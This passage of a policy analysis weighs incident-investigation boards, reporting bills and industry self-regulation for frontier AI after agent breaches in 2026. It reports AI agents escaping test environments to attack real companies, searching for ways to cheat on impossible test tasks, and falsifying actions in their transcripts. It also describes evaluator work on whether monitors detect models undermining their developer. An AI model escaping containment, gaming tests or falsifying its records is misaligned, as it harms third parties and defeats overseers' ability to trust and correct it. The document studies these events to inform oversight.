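It is uncertain whether either board would have investigated the Hugging Face case. Markey's bill partly targets AI models that escape from testing, but it focuses on attacks affecting federal systems and critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's description of the bill leaves room for other private victims, while SC Media's is narrower. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board could vote not to investigate, and Luttrell presented the bill as a response to foreign adversaries. Both bills start from harm to the victim's computers, so they might not cover an incident in which a model behaved alarmingly inside its developer's own network, though other developers could learn just as much from it.

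The bills also repeat some weaknesses of older boards. The ROOT CAUSE Act would provide a basis in statute, but it relies on CISA, which belongs to the same department that dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. By House Democrats' count, CISA has lost nearly 1,000 people, or about a third of its staff, since January 2025 (MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*). Markey's board would be outside any department, but a president could leave its seats empty, as has happened at the Chemical Safety Board, or dismiss its members under the ruling in *Slaughter*.

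A bill from Senator Mark Warner (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days. Officials such as the Commerce Secretary and the heads of NIST and CISA would choose its members. The members might coordinate the agencies well, but they would find it awkward to investigate the officials who chose them.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A bill creating an investigation board would therefore need some Republican votes, and either President Trump's signature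 or enough additional Republican votes to override his veto.

The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties, but lawmakers have put more effort into reporting rules than into investigation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. The act grew out of the draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. Trahan has been rewriting it to expand incident reporting and preserve stricter state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Senator Maria Cantwell's AI plan would also require developers to report a loss of control over autonomous agents.

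A federal reporting requirement therefore looks more likely to pass than an investigation board. The Commerce Department would still be relying on a company's own account of its failure, with no investigators to send. But the histories of ASRS and the Chemical Safety Board suggest that a steady supply of reports makes it easier to argue later for staff to examine them.

Congress may also investigate incidents itself. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Unlike a caucus, congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and the new Democratic chairs have promised to use them. But committee leaders were already lobbying against a single AI panel that would take over part of their work.

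### A year per crash

Critics of an NTSB for AI can argue that its investigations would take too long. The NTSB adopted its findings on the Washington collision 363 days after the crash. If the top-ranked AI model changed every seven weeks, it would change about seven times during an investigation of that length. By then, few developers would still be building on the exact model that failed, whereas airlines fly the same aircraft for decades.

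The objection is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic, partly because investigators can publish in stages. The NTSB sent the FAA its urgent recommendations on the helicopter route after 37 days, well within the seven weeks. Wijk and colleagues published 44 days after the end of the period they studied. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an AI incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, but suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

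The lessons may also apply to later models. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets in the Hugging Face test were impossible to break in the permitted way, and agents facing impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Any developer can use this finding when designing a test for any model. If OpenAI is right that its training rewarded the wrong behaviour, the same methods could produce the same problem in a later model. Similarly, the NTSB's most important findings about the Washington collision concerned a route, overworked controllers and years of ignored warnings, and would have mattered even if both aircraft had been the last of their type.

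Most of the delay in aviation comes after the investigation. The board first recommended ADS-B In in 2008, and it was still not required in late 2026. AI developers can change a training method or a security rule much faster than airlines can refit a fleet, so they could act on a finding within weeks if they accepted it. If they refused and the matter went to a regulator or Congress, the model involved would be long out of date before anyone had to comply.

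### Evidence that a company can delete or rerun

An AI board would depend on a reporting law more heavily than the NTSB does, because the records of an AI incident are on the developer's computers. After a plane crash, others can find the wreckage, and federal rules prohibit the airline from disturbing it. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but many AI failures would leave no trace outside the company. Kara notes in GovAI's brief that the public learned about the recent breaches only from the companies involved, their victims, independent researchers and government testers.

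AI incidents can leave excellent records. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning, whereas investigators of a plane crash have to infer what the pilots were thinking. But the records were incomplete. OpenAI collected the message board on July 20, a week after the period under study ended. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and many were missing small pieces. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

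The reviewers also had to consider whether the agents had tampered with the transcripts, a problem aircraft investigators don't face even when a flight recorder is damaged. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those reviewed, contained actions that an agent had falsified. The cases they found were all small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can in principle run the same model again under slightly different conditions. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, about 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Investigators could then change the instructions or remove the impossible tasks and see whether the failure became rarer. Reproducing the behaviour of 1,200 agents that influenced each other would be much harder, and someone would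 have to make sure that the agents did not attack anybody during the new run.

Wijk and colleagues could not try any of this with the model that made up about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI told them that even its own researchers had no access to the model. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would address part of the problem if it covered models as well as logs. Arnold and Llerena similarly cite the NTSB's rules on preserving wreckage. Having to keep a copy of a model would cost a developer little compared with training it.

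### Too few experts, and too many secrets

The three investigators did not have time to read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also made up about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

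A government board would face the same shortage, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, for much higher salaries than an agency can pay. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has argued that outside testing groups also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was defending a bill on testing models before release, but clearances would matter as much when investigating an incident involving weapons or intelligence work.

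Arnold and Llerena would let the board bring in outside experts such as METR, as the NTSB can. A board could also adopt the NTSB's party system and use technical staff from the developer under investigation. RAND's criticisms of that system would apply even more strongly, because a new board would have few experts of its own to check what the company's engineers said. Staff from rival developers could challenge those engineers, but would also learn about a competitor's methods.

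Developers fairly object that the details that explain a failure, such as how a company trains its models and what it rewards, are often the ones a competitor would most want. Published details of an attack could also help someone repeat it. Arnold and Llerena answer that Congress can protect confidential information by statute, limit each investigation to a particular incident, and give one agency priority so that a company does not face several inquiries at once. For routine reports, they would let companies combine and anonymise some of the information.

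Secrecy is also a problem in the voluntary system. OpenAI withheld part of the background on its main model to protect its intellectual property, and readers have to take the investigators' word that little else of importance is missing. A board with legal powers could read the secret material, decide how much of it the public needed, and publish its conclusion without the company's permission.

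## Self-regulation of AI developers on the nuclear model

AI companies could set up a body to learn from their failures without waiting for Congress, as nuclear utilities did in 1979 when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear companies inspect each other's plants through INPO. In a September 2026 Los Angeles Times article, David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California San Diego, urged AI companies to follow this model. He disclosed in the article that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institute well but has some stake in its reputation.

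Victor separates two jobs that people tend to lump together as regulation. One is to identify new risks and teach companies, officials and the public how to avoid the worst of them. The other is to set binding rules and punish companies that break them. INPO does the first job and leaves the second to the NRC. Victor thinks AI executives who call for regulation mostly mean the first job, but that some companies and the Trump administration fear the second so much that they resist any intervention.

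He also thinks reviewers have to know the technology from the inside, because a review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". He would start with the big companies working in the United States and expand later. A few companies control most of the market for the most advanced models, so even a handful of members would cover much of it.

The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj made a similar case in October, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He wants the companies to act before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences. He argues that they are hostages of one another, like Rees's utilities, but he adds that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model, others may take it as permission to do the same. A utility in 1979 gained nothing by copying a careless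 neighbour. The AI companies' dependence on each other therefore gives them a reason to race, as well as the reason the utilities had to police each other.

Victor accepts that the comparison is imperfect. In the KPBS radio interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he distinguished the risk of operating a technology from the risk of inventing it. Nuclear experience is mainly about operation, and he would look to fields such as genetic engineering for lessons about invention. An INPO evaluator can compare one control room with dozens of others, but nobody has comparable experience with the next AI model because it doesn't exist yet.

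### Five designs

The proposal that has gone furthest came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The first step would be embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would eventually negotiate with China. Victor said the evaluators' role resembles INPO's but lacks the independence it needs.

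In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, outlined a body that borrows from self-regulation in parts of the financial industry. The best-known American example of such self-regulation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every brokerage firm must belong to it, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes and enforces rules for its members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, approves the rules and hears appeals.

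Thomas worked out such a design for AI in April. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above some threshold, such as computing or research spending, to join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum would write binding rules, and minor changes to them would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. If a model scored above the limit on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer skipped those tests, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer.

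That would give the Forum the power INPO lacked at Peach Bottom, but it would also combine the two jobs Victor wants to keep apart. A developer might be slow to tell the Forum about a near miss if the Forum could take its product off the market, much as pilots would not admit their mistakes to the FAA.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress that would require independent audits, relies on independent verification organisations. A California bill, SB 813, proposed bodies of the same name. As Thomas described it, a state commission would license these organisations, and a developer that passed their checks would get some protection from lawsuits. He objected that developers could choose not to take part, and that the bill gave them no direct role in setting the standards, even though they know the technology best.

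The fifth design is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. It says each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Companies also don't have to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

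In the table, a dash means that summaries of the design do not specify the point.

| Design | Who pays | Who joins | Who sees the findings | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, for comparison | Member companies | Every company operating a commercial plant | The company, its mutual insurer and NRC inspectors | Suspension, which would make insurance harder to get |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | No settled system | Developers that choose to | The company, and the public after redactions | No penalty |
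| Financial self-regulation, Hassabis's model (FINRA) | Industry fees | Every brokerage firm, by law | — | Fines, suspension or a permanent ban |
| Thomas's supervised body | Developers' fees | Every developer above a legal threshold | The body and its supervising agency | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban |
| FRONTIER Act's verification organisations | — | Developers the act covers | — | The company would breach a federal requirement |
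| White House accord | — | Six signatories | The company and its board | No penalty |

The accord is loosely worded. Its signatories "believe" each company "should" have the controls, and they use "will" only about their meetings. A former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the American committee that screens foreign investment pointed this out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, noted that the accord closely resembles pledges many of the same companies made to President Biden in 2023. Those pledges did not stop AI agents from escaping their test environments in the summer of 2026.

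Supporters see the flexibility as an advantage. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that a company can choose a skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It adds that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The FTC does have that power, but it would be easier to use if the companies' promises were more definite.

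### The evaluators so far

By early December 2026 nobody had founded an AI equivalent of INPO, but two companies had given outsiders internal access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The six employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

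These terms are much better than those METR was used to. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on the GPT-5.6 Sol model, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the report. The new terms were also hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

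Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. But it still chooses them, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

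OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
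- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the agreements fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.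 Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Even so, these rules would have made it hard to learn that operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty, which came out because people at the plant could go to the regulator.

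The arrangements also differ from INPO's in that neither company's evaluators come from a rival developer, and no gathering of chief executives hears how each company compares with the others. METR works inside both companies, so it comes closest to a common inspector, though confidentiality may limit what it can share between them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The published terms cover access and publication in detail, but they do not oblige either company to fix the problems evaluators find.

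Much of the industry's testing still took place inside the companies in mid-November, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Would one company's accident hurt the rest?

INPO operated under conditions that the AI industry may not share. One was the fear that an accident at one company would ruin the others. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that after Fukushima, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany decided to close all 17 of its own.

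AI shows signs of the same effect. According to Daalder's *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, when OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked its own logs and found that its models had escaped a test environment three times and attacked real companies. By September the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies together.

But the financial loss has fallen mostly on the company responsible. OpenAI paused its own training after the breach, while its competitors could carry on. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for all utilities, and households could not switch to a safer one. AI customers who lose confidence in one developer can move to another, so a small disaster at one company might help its rivals. A large one would probably hurt them all, but AI executives have to believe this without having seen it, whereas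 the utilities had just seen it happen.

### Insurance

AI has no equivalent of NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, which reads INPO's evaluations and can decline to cover a badly run plant. Yet Victor told KPBS that AI companies may already face massive liability for what their agents have done.

Thomas doubts that insurers could do much to discipline AI developers. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides another layer above that. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, so the developer has little reason to insure the part it could never pay. Insurers also struggle to price a risk when the data are secret and soon out of date, as they did for decades with computer security.

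Insurers eventually improved computer security by insisting on basic measures such as installing software updates promptly. They could require similar basics of AI developers, such as keeping complete logs and isolating models during dangerous tests. This would raise standards at the worst companies, but nobody yet knows which practices make the most advanced models safe.

NEIL also had an advantage that an AI insurer would lack, because it covers damage to its members' own plants, which they were anxious to protect. When an AI agent breaks into another company, most of the damage is to someone other than the agent's developer. The closer parallel is nuclear liability insurance, but those insurers never received INPO's reports.

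### A regulator in the background

Victor told KPBS that almost every successful case of self-regulation happened because a government was ready to do something worse. American power companies, for example, organised to make the grid more reliable after a huge blackout in the Northeast because they knew inflexible rules would follow if they didn't. He thinks AI's biggest problem is that there is no such threat, and in his article he doubted that any president could now make one credible.

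The federal record in 2026 mostly supports his view. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown. Sanger described the government's AI testing centre as a bit player. The Atlantic Council argued in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

AI developers do face some threats from government. California already requires reports of certain incidents, New York will do so from January, and the European Union has its own rules. The FTC planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the leading developers. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, although a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

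Not all of the companies are resisting regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation in November. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he offered them as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws. His opposition matters because state laws are most of the legal pressure American developers currently face. Still, no American agency can shut down an AI developer the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

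### Competition and antitrust law

Utilities in 1979 did not compete for customers, but AI developers compete for customers, investors and engineers. Thomas gives examples of how this competition weakens their promises. Anthropic dropped a guarantee about the safety of new models, explaining that a unilateral commitment made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI spent less time testing models before release.

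Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which every company might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. INPO's members had a milder version of this problem, because a utility could save money by spending less on safety but could not take another's customers.

Companies can cooperate while competing. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms that compete for the same business, and American nuclear companies kept sharing safety information after some of them became rivals. AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings. But the law requires brokers to follow FINRA's rules, so they don't lose business to firms that ignore the rules.

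Antitrust law is another obstacle, because courts may treat an agreement between competitors to hold back a product as an illegal restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the companies that working together would attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what the companies may do. An article in Lawfare argues that a joint pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the most likely to raise antitrust objections. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wanted the government's help with them.

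The legal risk depends on what the industry body does. Companies can tell each other how an agent escaped without fixing prices or limiting supply, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models might do either. An institute that kept to INPO's work of reviewing members and spreading lessons would run less risk than one that tried to carry out Amodei's second step. Congress could remove most of the doubt by creating a supervised body, which is one of Thomas's main arguments for his design.

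### Borrowed staff

About 60 of INPO's staff are on loan from nuclear companies. Victor does not expect AI developers to lend staff as readily, since few would give up important employees or risk their secrets leaving with them. He thinks an AI counterpart to INPO could instead hire from the many good engineers who worry about where AI is going, if it paid them well. Thomas would put some lent staff on technical committees and use members' fees to pay the rest of the staff market wages, which a government agency cannot do.

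The embedded teams show that capable people are willing to do this work, but also how few of them there are. METR and Apollo each have six people on assignments inside companies that are training some of the world's most complicated software. The developers want the same people. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

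An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may also go easy on it. INPO's borrowed staff usually returned to their own utility, so they had less reason to please the plant they were inspecting, and they brought back ideas their utility could use. METR's staff can learn how Anthropic monitors its models, but they don't work for another AI company that could adopt the same methods.

### Open models and Chinese developers

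Every company that operated a commercial reactor in the United States belonged to INPO, so none could avoid its inspections and undercut the rest. AI has an advantage here because few companies build the most advanced models. Even xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, signed the accord. But the accord was a single page with no penalties, so signing it committed companies to little, and Victor suspected that Microsoft and Meta were less keen on oversight than Anthropic.

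Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and change the models. A review body could examine such a model before release, but neither the body nor the developer could withdraw it afterwards. The people who altered it would not be members of the body. Victor accepts that open and closed models may need different treatment. AI Central objects that small developers of open models would have to build the internal audit teams and board committees that the largest companies already have.

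Chinese developers are even harder to include. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. Amodei had also called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which probably made cooperation less attractive.

INPO could be useful at home without foreign members because a foreign reactor could not take an Ohio utility's customers, but a Chinese AI developer can offer its models to the same customers as an American one. Victor would still begin with the American companies, and nuclear history partly supports him. The world association came ten years after INPO, and if the American industry had waited for Soviet operators in 1979, it would have had no institute. An American body could improve the developers that now lead the field, but it would not stop a member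 from citing Chinese competition as a reason to leave.

### Large enough to act on?

Victor thinks probably none of the incidents up to September was serious enough to inspire a real system of self-regulation. But he doesn't want to wait for a worse one, because in the meantime more companies in America, China and elsewhere will learn to build advanced models, each with its own ideas and risks, and agreement among them will get harder.

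Others believe the warning has already come. After the July breaches, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argued that governments should now control AI as they do nuclear technology. He finds it absurd to leave a technology almost unregulated when the head of a leading company compares it to material for nuclear weapons. His argument is also a criticism of the INPO model, because nobody leaves the control of such material to the companies that make it.

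The breach had the effects expected of a focusing event. It changed how some executives talked. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. Within four months, the White House had its accord and two developers had agreed to take in outside evaluators.

The 2026 incidents only partly match Birkland's definition, though. They revealed possible harm, but a focusing event should also be rare. By Sanger's account, new cases of misbehaving agents were emerging almost daily, and the companies nearly always discovered them after they had happened. People can get used to frequent small failures, as controllers in Washington did with the helicopters. Some research on policy change suggests that a long series of incidents may still make reform possible, but it gives companies no deadline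 for acting.

The results so far fit Victor's view better. The breaches were serious enough to prompt voluntary promises, but AI Central points out that the accord demanded less than its signatories had been asking the government to impose on them that same month. Nobody gave an outside body power over any of the companies. The nuclear utilities, by contrast, created INPO within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and paid for inspectors who could embarrass any of them.

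### If the first accident is too large

Three Mile Island was small enough for the utilities to recover and learn from it. Thomas argues that AI's worst accidents could be irreversible and too large to compensate for, so courts and investigators would act too late. He wants models tested before release and ways to halt dangerous ones.

In September, Amodei gave a more immediate example, warning that within six to 12 months badly behaved agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Amodei sells AI and also wants its development to slow down, and other people put the dangers much lower. Even damage on that scale would leave survivors who could set up an institution, unlike the disasters that the most worried researchers have in mind.

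Uncertainty about the size of the first accident is a reason to start early. If the fears are exaggerated, the companies will have spent some money and engineers' time on an institute that still helps them avoid costly break-ins. If the fears are right, an institute founded after the accident may be useless. But this reasoning supports any early precaution, including a government regulator, so it does not show that the companies should run the institute themselves.

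### Who writes the rules

Critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in that position might benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down.

AI Central bases a more specific version of the charge on a line in the accord, which suggests that its measures might later make sense as law. If Congress acted on that suggestion, six companies would have drafted the rules and shown that they complied before anyone else had to. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has likewise described the leading companies' safety campaign as a way of keeping competitors out. His suspicion could make an industry body harder to set up, because the FTC enforces antitrust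 law.

Thomas replies that building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so complying with safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. He would also put independent directors on the body's board, let the public comment on its rules and allow the supervising agency to reject them. His reply answers the objection for a rival as large as xAI, but it is less convincing for a university or a small developer if the rules later spread to cheaper models. The threshold for joining would therefore matter a great deal.

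The critics can also point to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which attracted dirtier companies when members only had to report on themselves. Embedded evaluators who can publish without permission are already a stronger check than self-reporting, but the accord by itself is not, because a company can choose its auditor, keep the report private and remain a signatory whatever the auditor finds.

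Limiting an AI institute to Victor's first job, learning, would reduce the risk that companies write rules for their own benefit, but would not remove it. Federal rules came to rely on INPO's training accreditation and on the oil industry's own safety standard. Regulators without their own experts tend to borrow the industry's standards, and the first companies to join an AI institute would have the most influence over those standards.
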